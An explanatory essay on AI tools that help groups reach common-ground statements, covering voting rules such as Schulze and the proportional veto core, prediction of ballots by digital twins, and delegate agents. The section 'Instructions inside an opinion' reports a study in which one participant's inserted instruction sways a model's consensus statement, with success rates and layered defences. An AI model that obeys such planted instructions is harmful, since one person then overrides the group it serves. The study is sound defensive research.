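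### What its designers now say

In the 2026 article, several of the system's designers call the voting rule a "transparent lever" because an organiser can change it without retraining any model. An earlier version of the system estimated how much each person would like a statement, then combined the estimates by either weighting everyone equally or counting only the least satisfied person. The designers switched to rankings because they doubted that strength of preference could be compared between people, and because people have an incentive to exaggerate. Arrow and Maskin also gave these reasons.

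The designers are more cautious about groups larger than those they tested. A statement that a thousand people endorse might be short and bland, and it would be hard for anyone to check whether it reflects a thousand paragraphs. They suggest working in layers. First, 100 tables of ten people each agree on a statement. The tables are then grouped into ten clusters of ten, each cluster combines its tables' statements, and a last round combines the clusters' statements. People could inspect the text at every level.

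Layers make the result easier to check but can weaken its claim to represent the group. If a bare majority decided at each level, 216 people out of 1,000 (six at each of six tables in each of six clusters) could determine the final text.

Tessler and colleagues also note that the system relies on people stating their opinions honestly, and that nobody knows how people would behave if a real policy depended on the text. The researchers therefore regard its statements as proposals for a group to criticise and vote on, not as binding decisions. A statement can also record what the group accepts and what it still disputes.

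### Can a slight majority override everyone else?

In March 2026, Chooi and colleagues argued that Schulze is the wrong rule for finding common ground. Suppose 51 people rank three statements X > Y > Z and 49 rank them Y > Z > X. X wins under Schulze because it beats each of the others by 51 to 49. But 49 people rank X last, while everyone ranks Y first or second. The 2024 finding that minorities had their fair share of influence doesn't rule this out, because it is an average over many groups, and a minority may still be overridden in any one of them.

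They propose a standard that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A coalition can *block* an option if all its members prefer a large enough set of other options to it:

share of options they all prefer > 1 − coalition's share of the people.

The *proportional veto core* consists of the options that no coalition can block. To block an option, a coalition with 30 per cent of the people must agree that more than 70 per cent of the options are better, so it can only block one near the bottom of every member's list. For a coalition with 60 per cent of the people, the threshold falls to 40 per cent.

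In the original town, 40 residents rank shops > square > park, 35 rank park > square > shops, and 25 rank square > shops > park:

- The 35 park supporters prefer two thirds of the options to the shops. They need more than 65 per cent, and two thirds is 66.7, so they can block the shops.
- The 65 residents who rank the park last also prefer two thirds of the options to it. They need only 35 per cent, so they can block the park easily.
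- Nobody prefers both other options to the square. The largest coalition against it is the 40 shop supporters, who prefer one third of the options and would need more than 60 per cent.

Only the square cannot be blocked. The shops fail narrowly, since 33 residents would have been too few to block them. To measure how narrowly an option fails, Chooi and colleagues add a number ε to the right-hand side of the condition, which makes blocking harder. The smallest ε at which an option is not blocked is its *critical ε*. It is 0 for the square, about 0.017 for the shops and 0.317 for the park.

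When the options are X, Y and Z, the 49 can block X and everyone together can block Z, so only Y is left. The veto core uses only rankings, so the option left can still have low welfare even if it looks like common ground. The square, for example, has low welfare when second choices are worth 1.

### Removing one statement at a time

A group can find a statement in or near the core without ranking every statement. A language model generates a batch of statements, and a person picked at random says which one they like least. That statement is removed, and the process repeats, with a new random pick each time, until one statement is left.

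No coalition of those who took turns can block the last remaining statement, *a*. Whenever a member of the coalition removed a statement, *a* was still on the list, so the member liked the removed statement less than *a*. The coalition therefore removed none of the statements that all its members prefer to *a*. If the batch had *m* statements and the coalition took *t* of the *m* − 1 turns, its members can all prefer at most *m* − *t* − 1 statements to *a*, which is always too few for a coalition of that size to block it.

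This guarantee covers only the sampled people and statements, and small samples can mislead. If the town drew one statement for each of its three options, two residents would take turns, and the square would win 62 per cent of the time, the shops 26 per cent and the park 12 per cent.

Chooi and colleagues prove that roughly 1/ε² statements, multiplied by a slowly growing factor, are enough to bring the result within ε of the core for the whole population. For an ε of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives about 10,800 statements and almost as many turns, regardless of population size. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. Just 30 statements would very probably include a suitable one, but identifying it is harder than producing it.

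Nobody can quickly pick a least favourite from 10,800 texts. People could compare two at a time, but covering every pair would take about 58 million comparisons. Getting the full guarantee would therefore require a model to make most of these comparisons on people's behalf.

Much smaller samples worked well in simulations. For each of six American political topics, Chooi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini play 100 invented people, write a statement from each one's point of view, and rank all 100 statements as each person would. Several voting rules then chose a statement using only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. The table gives the average critical ε of their choices, measured against all 100 and multiplied by 100, so lower is better:

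| Rule | Abortion | Healthcare | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Borda count | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Schulze | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Instant runoff | 2.03 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Plurality | 8.65 | 1.58 | 1.28 |
| Random statement | 6.09 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The veto rule, a relative of the elimination procedure, always picks from the core of the sample, so it was bound to do well on this measure. It is more informative that plurality did worse than a random pick on all six topics. With 20 statements on the ballot, a statement can win with the first-choice votes of a few people even if most people dislike it. Schulze's average was at most about 1 on every topic. It can override a large minority, but in these simulations it seldom chose a statement far outside the core.

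A language model also wrote common-ground statements directly, without an election. For a mixed population, this worked about as well as Schulze. When all the simulated voters were conservatives, the model wrote compromises on abortion that suited a different public. Their average critical ε was 0.28 when the model was given only the topic and 0.11 when it was given descriptions of the voters, compared with 0.001 for the veto rule.

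### The share of statements on each side

The veto core's result depends on how many statements of each kind the model writes, which Chooi and colleagues regard as an advantage. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral summaries and one statement that insults a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insult. If people see the neutral summaries as interchangeable, the Schulze method in effect chooses between two options, and the insult wins. Under the veto core, any minority larger than 1 per cent can block the insult, because it prefers the other 99 per cent of the statements.

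The same feature gives power to whoever sets up the model. Suppose the model writes many texts for the town, each proposing shops, a square or a park, and residents treat all texts with the same proposal as one option:

| Share of texts for shops, square, park | Options nobody can block |
|---|---|
| One third each | Square |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | Shops and square |
| 62%, 19%, 19% | Shops |

In the last row, the 40 shop supporters prefer 62 per cent of the texts to the square, just above the 60 per cent they need to block it. The square was previously the only acceptable option and is now blocked, although no resident has changed their mind. A developer who could bias the model towards shops would gain more by doing so than by adding a second version of the plan under the Borda count.

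One remedy is to have the model write statements from the viewpoints of randomly chosen group members, as in the simulations, so that common views produce more statements. Another is to weight each option by its total utility. With these weights, only the square remains if second choices in the town are worth 8, but both the shops and the square remain if they are worth 1. The weights make the result reflect strength of preference, but a group that knew them could simply pick the option with the highest total utility.

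The core can also contain many statements, and it provides no way to choose among them. Chooi and colleagues suggest taking the one with the highest Borda count, which would combine a veto for minorities with a rough estimate of welfare.

### Writing for the least satisfied person

All of these rules wait for complete statements and then choose among them. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) apply a standard of fairness while the text is being written. Language models write one *token* at a time, a word or part of a word, and give each possible next token a probability. Blair and Larson prompt a separate copy of a model with each participant's opinion. If a participant's copy finds a text likely, they take this as a sign that the participant would agree with it. A text's score is the lowest it gets from any copy:

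score(X) = the minimum over participants i of the sum, over the tokens in X, of log(probability of the token according to i's copy).

This method applies maximin to writing. Picking the best token at each step tends to produce evasive text, because a vague word offends nobody. A phrase such as "lower the voting age" may score badly until the words "for local elections only" follow it. The search therefore keeps several unfinished versions, four in the experiments, and drops the weakest as it goes.

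Blair and Larson tested this on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model can predict a text more easily, for the worst-off participant. It averaged 2.9 for their search, 6.4 for the best of four ordinary drafts and 9.7 for a version of the Habermas Machine built on the same small model. The original machine's statements scored 15.7, perhaps partly because a different model had written them.

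No participant rated any of these texts, and the search optimised the same quantity the test measured. When Blair and Larson compared such probabilities with ratings that 42 people gave to statements about abortion, the correlation was positive but fairly low. The scores may also not be comparable between people. If a participant writes in an unusual style, their copy of the model may assign every text a low probability, and the search would then optimise mostly for that one person.

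For groups willing to use chance, Blair and Larson also design a lottery for choosing among texts. It sets the probabilities to maximise the product of everyone's expected utilities, and no coalition could do better with its proportional share of the probability. If 60 people want only text A and the other 40 want only text B, A has a 60 per cent chance of being chosen and B has a 40 per cent chance. The guarantee applies to the lottery, not to the single text drawn.

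### Which "best" each tool adopts

The differences between these standards are easiest to see when they are applied to the same group. Suppose five people rate three statements from 0 to 10:

| Statement | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Q | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 33 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

We assume that everyone is honest and approves statements they rate 6 or higher. We also assume that persons 1 to 3 form one opinion group, that persons 4 and 5 form the other, and that every predicted ballot is correct.

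| Tool or rule | What counts as best | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | The Condorcet winner, or the Schulze winner if majorities cycle | P |
| Polis | The highest product of approval rates across groups | Q |
| Remesh | The highest approval in the group that likes it least | Q |
| Proportional veto core | No coalition is large enough to block it | Q |
| Blair and Larson's search | The highest score from the least satisfied person | R |

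P wins each head-to-head vote 3 to 2, but Persons 4 and 5 can block it because they make up 40 per cent of the group and prefer two thirds of the statements to it. R offends nobody, but three of the five people like it least.

Q also has the highest total, but none of these tools adds up the ratings. If persons 1 and 2 gave Q a 6 instead of an 8, every choice in the table would stay the same, but P would have the highest welfare, by 30 to 29.

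## Who writes the options and who casts the votes in an AI tool

The comparison of statements P, Q and R assumed that the texts already existed and that every predicted ballot was correct. In a working tool, a model often writes the texts and predicts some of the ballots. A fair counting rule can't correct mistakes in either step, because it uses only the texts and ballots it is given.

### Drafts as an agenda

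The chair who exploited the majority cycle chose the order of the votes. A model that drafts the options has the simpler power of determining what people can vote for. If every draft for the town's site is for either shops or a park, no counting rule can pick the square.

This can happen by accident. Suppose a model writes 16 drafts, each with a 5 per cent chance of proposing a square. The chance that none of them does is 0.95¹⁶, or 44 per cent. With 32 drafts it is still 19 per cent.

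Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine had no mechanism to make its drafts diverse beyond avoiding exact duplicates. They think the drafts together should match the mix of majority and minority views in the group, while single drafts can favor one side or contain different compromises. Their method of tracing whose opinions a text reflects could help check this, but it works badly for the most useful drafts, since a good compromise may contain an idea that nobody had written down.

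The machine's second round gives some protection, but only if a participant thinks of a square and asks for one when criticising the first statement.

A more systematic remedy is to select the drafts in proportion to people's views, as generative social choice does for slates. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) show in *Generative Social Choice* how the method's guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. Suppose 100 residents want a slate of at most 500 words, so a 100-word text takes up 20 residents' share. With a perfect model, no group of 20 would miss out on a 100-word text they would all rate highly. With an imperfect one, the guarantee covers only groups somewhat larger than 20, and only if they rate their assigned texts well below the missing one. This weaker guarantee holds even if nobody knows beforehand how large the model's errors are.

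In four tests on drug reviews and a Polis discussion, this method represented people better than four simpler ones. But its slate, like any other of this kind, can leave out the compromise.

### How accurate predicted ballots are

Prediction errors matter most in small groups. Suppose three of five people prefer text X to text Y, and a model predicts each person's preference correctly 75 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, the predicted ballots show a majority for X only 62 per cent of the time. If all five prefer X, the figure rises to 90 per cent.

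In a larger group, independent prediction errors shrink the margin but usually leave the winner unchanged. Sixty of the town's 100 residents prefer the square to the shops, and predictions that are right 75 per cent of the time would give the square about 55 votes. Errors that all favour one side do more harm. If a model wrongly counts 15 of the square's 60 supporters as preferring the shops and is right about everyone else, the shops win by 55 to 45, even though 85 per cent of the predictions are right.

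A language model can realistically predict a person's answers about 75 per cent of the time. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used data from 267 Brazilians who chose between pairs of policies during the 2022 presidential election. Models trained on half of the participants predicted the choices of the other half from facts such as age, education and political orientation. The best model was right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. More personal detail doesn't guarantee a much higher figure. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) cites a study in which models based on two-hour interviews and surveys matched 72.8 per cent of a person's survey answers. People repeated only 79.5 per cent of their own answers two weeks later, so the models came fairly close to the practical limit.

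Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report much less encouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built "digital twins", models that imitate particular people, from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins and the people then answered new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. Accuracy was measured as 100 per cent minus the average gap between the two answers, expressed as a percentage of the scale's range. For example, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale scores 83 per cent.

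| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| A model told nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| A model told 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| A model given over 500 answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Almost all of the accuracy came from guessing what a typical person would say. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. According to Peng and colleagues, the twins' average answer was typically about as far from the true average as the average from a poll of ten people would be.

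These correlations show how well twins distinguish one person from another on a single question. A ballot ranks several options for one person, so the correlations are an imperfect measure of how well a twin can predict it. They still matter because a group statement is supposed to settle differences between people. If the predicted ballots are all close to the model's default answer, the tool will mostly return that default, even though it appears to hold an election.

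The Brazilian results were better, probably because the models had trained on other people's choices among the same 67 policies. The models' predictions also helped estimate how popular each policy was among all participants. The choices of a random 5 per cent of participants accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in popularity, and adding a model's predictions for some of the others raised this to about 75 per cent.

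However, a model can estimate how a group divides on an issue without accurately predicting each member's vote. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports that asking a model directly for a demographic group's split generally works better than simulating its members one at a time. That helps pollsters, but a tool that gives every participant a vote has to predict individuals.

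### Whose ballots the models get wrong

Predictions were more accurate for more educated people in both studies that compared education levels. All six models in the Brazilian study predicted college-educated participants better than others, and the twins were also more accurate for people with higher incomes. Tessler and colleagues warn that models may also misread people who write in non-standard English or another language. They compare this to a confusing ballot paper that some voters struggle to fill in.

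The political pattern is less consistent. The Brazilian models' predictions were better for liberals than for conservatives or centrists. In both American studies, predictions were best for moderates, and in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* they worsened towards either extreme. A town therefore can't assume it knows which residents a model will predict poorly, and would have to test this on its own participants.

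*CIDER* (2026) tested whether models could predict which personal information people would agree to share. The models generally did worse when people's choices differed more, which is also when a group most needs a vote. The drop was smaller for stronger models.

But a larger model is not always better. In the 2024 Habermas Machine experiments, the small Chinchilla model that predicted the ballots beat a much larger general-purpose model, mainly because it had trained on rankings by people doing the same task. Newer studies mostly support this. In *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026), models trained on people's ratings of group recommendations came closer to those ratings than versions without that training, which were too positive. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that a small trained model's judgements of summaries correlated with people's at about 0.48, against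 about 0.20 for the best general model.

The training has to fit the task. Peng and colleagues also tried Centaur, a model trained on a large collection of psychology experiments, and it did worse than an ordinary GPT model. Most of these comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct them, and asking a follow-up question whenever a prediction is uncertain. The Habermas Machine already limits the effect of wrong predictions by letting participants rank the finalist drafts themselves, but a wrong prediction can still keep a good draft from reaching them.

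### Agents that deliberate for people

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents take part in debates in people's place. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open debates and joins those where it judges its notes to be sufficient. It then writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the available statements and may add one of its own if an important position seems to be missing.

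The site picks the winner using the Schulze rule and recounts whenever anything changes. A new statement sits in the middle of each agent's existing ranking until that agent next reviews the debate. Users can edit their agent's notes, opinions, rankings and statements at any time. By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 debates.

Agents wrote more similar opinions when they worked from their notes alone than when they first interviewed the user about the topic. Average similarity within a debate was 0.745 without an interview and 0.649 with one, where identical texts score 1. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar, and longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive.

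Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who agree to an interview may differ from those who don't. Still, the result fits the twin study, in which 500 answers barely moved a model from its default. A debate among such agents could show a consensus that their users don't share.

Users are supposed to catch these errors, but few look for them. Of 91 people whose agents had submitted opinions, only 8 had ever revised one, even though a weekly email pointed them to the action most likely to misrepresent them. Correcting the notes affects only future debates, so an active agent can leave the same mistake in many old ones.

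Letting the agents write the statements seems to have worked better than leaving this to a central model. Low and colleagues compared ten methods on ten debates. Two AI judges assessed how often each method's statement represented a user better than a statement written in a single step, and rated from 1 to 5 how ready it was for a policymaker to act on. Four of the methods show the pattern:

| Method | Represents users better (GPT judge / Claude judge) | Readiness for action (GPT / Claude) |
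|---|---|---|
| One model writes one statement | Baseline, 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| The same, with an instruction to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One model writes 15 drafts and agents rank them | 24% / 36% | 2.3 / 1.8 |
| Agents write and rank the statements | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |

The agents' statements had developed over weeks, while the other methods had a single round. The two judges also disagreed about the specific statement, which one preferred in 26 per cent of comparisons and the other in 87 per cent. No user rated any of the texts. The trade-off between the two qualities is easier to believe, because a text that names a deadline and who must meet it gives people more to object to.

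Part of the purpose of discussion is to let people hear the other side and perhaps change their minds. People who delegate it also lose that chance, unless they read the result afterwards.

### Summaries of hundreds of opinions

When an organiser wants an account of what people said, the model summarises their opinions. To measure how well models do this, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then judged a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and how neutral it was, and whether it was suitable for making policy.

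The researchers trained a small model on these judgements and used it to score summaries by 18 language models. The best, GPT-5 Mini, averaged 0.62 and the worst 0.55. A score of 0.62 corresponds to about 4 out of 5, because the scale from 0 to 1 extends beyond the five-point ratings at both ends. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, then levelled off at about 100 opinions.

For two questions, the researchers collected 1,000 further opinions each and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. Summaries did a worse job of representing those who said yes. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs, or about two thirds of a point on the five-point scale, and was about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. In a second test, software picked out opinions with unusual content. The average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04, compared with at most 0.002 for randomly chosen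 groups.

The two tests identified mostly different people. Some who felt alone in their view had written something quite common, while others had made a rare argument without realising it was rare. A tool that protects only people who call themselves a minority would miss most of the unusual arguments.

A gap doesn't prove that a summary is unfair. If 5 per cent of residents hold a view and a 20-sentence summary gives it one sentence, the coverage is proportionate, but those residents may still feel less well represented than people whose view fills half the summary. The scores also come from a model that agrees only moderately with individual human judgements.

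### Instructions inside an opinion

Under an ordinary voting rule, a dishonest participant can change only their own ballot. A language model takes everyone's opinions as text, so a participant can insert an instruction about what the model should write. If the model follows the instruction, one person has changed how it processes everyone's opinions.

Gudiño-Rosero tested this with opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments. In groups of three to six, he replaced one opinion with an instruction and had seven models write a consensus statement. He counted only cases where the original statement had matched the group's majority.

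Evenly divided or undecided groups were the most exposed to these instructions. When the instruction favoured a proposal, 79 per cent of ambiguous statements and 58 per cent of opposing ones switched to supporting it. Instructions against a proposal worked less often, switching 49 per cent of ambiguous statements and 35 per cent of supportive ones. Direct commands were more effective than emotional appeals or invented evidence. For nearly all the models, instructions in line with right-wing unionist parties succeeded more often than those in line with left-wing pro-independence parties.

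Some of the change in divided groups may not have been an error. Replacing one of four opinions can turn a tie into a majority, and a model that followed the new majority would be working as intended.

He then added defences to one of the models, one after another:

| Defence | Statements that shifted |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A second model detects and deletes inserted instructions | 47.7% |
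| The drafting model also receives only each person's stance and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| The drafting model also learns to count the stances before it writes | 20.2% |

The detector caught more than 99 per cent of the inserted instructions and deleted no genuine opinions, yet nearly half of the statements still went wrong. Untrained models are poor at working out what the majority thinks, so many of their own mistakes remained after the interference was removed. The full set of defences also changed the stance of about 15 per cent of statements when nobody had interfered, and a list of reasons can leave out much of what a person meant. A more skilful attacker might also get past the detector.

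The models in this test wrote a single statement, and nobody voted on it afterwards. When participants rank the final texts themselves, as they do with the Habermas Machine, an inserted instruction can still distort the drafts but can't alter anyone's ballot.

### A thousand people at tables of ten

Tessler and colleagues propose reaching 1,000 people by dividing them into 100 tables of ten, grouped into ten clusters. The main reason for these layers is now to make the result easier to check, since it might include opinions that the model made up. Technical limits matter less than they did, because the amount of text that leading models can take in grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. A resident could read the ten paragraphs from their own table, the ten table statements in their cluster and the ten cluster statements. Reading these 30 texts instead of 1,000 would show them at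 which stage an idea had dropped out.

The 216 people could decide the result through bare majorities only if they sat in exactly the right places, which is extremely unlikely with random seating. But if neighbours sit together, or an organiser chooses the seats, the risk is the same as with electoral districts.

Random seating causes a different problem, because a minority's share of the results shrinks at each stage. Suppose 40 per cent of the 1,000 hold one view, the rest hold the opposite view, and a coin toss settles ties. The minority would win about 27 per cent of the tables but only about 6 per cent of the clusters. The last round would probably include at most one cluster statement with the minority's view.

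In *The distortion of distributed voting*, Filos-Ratsikas, Micha and Voudouris (2019) calculate how much welfare a group can lose when districts vote separately and the option that wins the most districts is elected. Suppose ten districts of 100 people choose among ten options, and each person's utilities add up to 1. Each district picks the option that is best for its own people, based on their exact utilities.

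In the first district, everyone values all ten options equally, and A wins the tie. In the second, everyone wants only B. Each of the other eight districts has its own local favourite, and everyone there values it and B at 1/2 each, but the local favourite wins the tie. Each option has now won one district, and A wins the final tie-break. A's total welfare is 10. B's is 10 + 100 + 8 × 50 = 510, or 51 times as much.

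| Ten options | Worst case, one pool of voters | Worst case, ten equal districts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total utility wins | 1 | 51 |
| Plurality rule | 51 | 751 |

These extremes depend on a series of unlucky ties, but milder versions happen. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues cite the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2016, in which the candidate with the most votes nationwide lost.

The proposal differs from these elections because each stage produces a new text and doesn't have to choose one of the ten it received. B was acceptable almost everywhere, so many tables might mention it as a second choice, and a cluster could then build its statement around it. This works only if the table statements record second choices and objections, because the next stage can't recover B from statements that contain only the winning option.

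There is little evidence on merging opinions in stages, and it is mixed. Gudiño-Rosero simulated Swiss political parties with AI agents based on lawmakers' records. In one version, a single mediator wrote each party's statement. In the other, every faction had its own mediator before a final merger. The factions' agents recognised their views better in the staged version for the Greens and the Centre party, and better in the single-mediator version for the other parties.

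An organiser could preserve more minority views by having each table send the next round the number of people who accepted its statement, along with a statement from those who didn't. A view held by 400 people would then still count for 400 in the last round, though everyone would have more to read.
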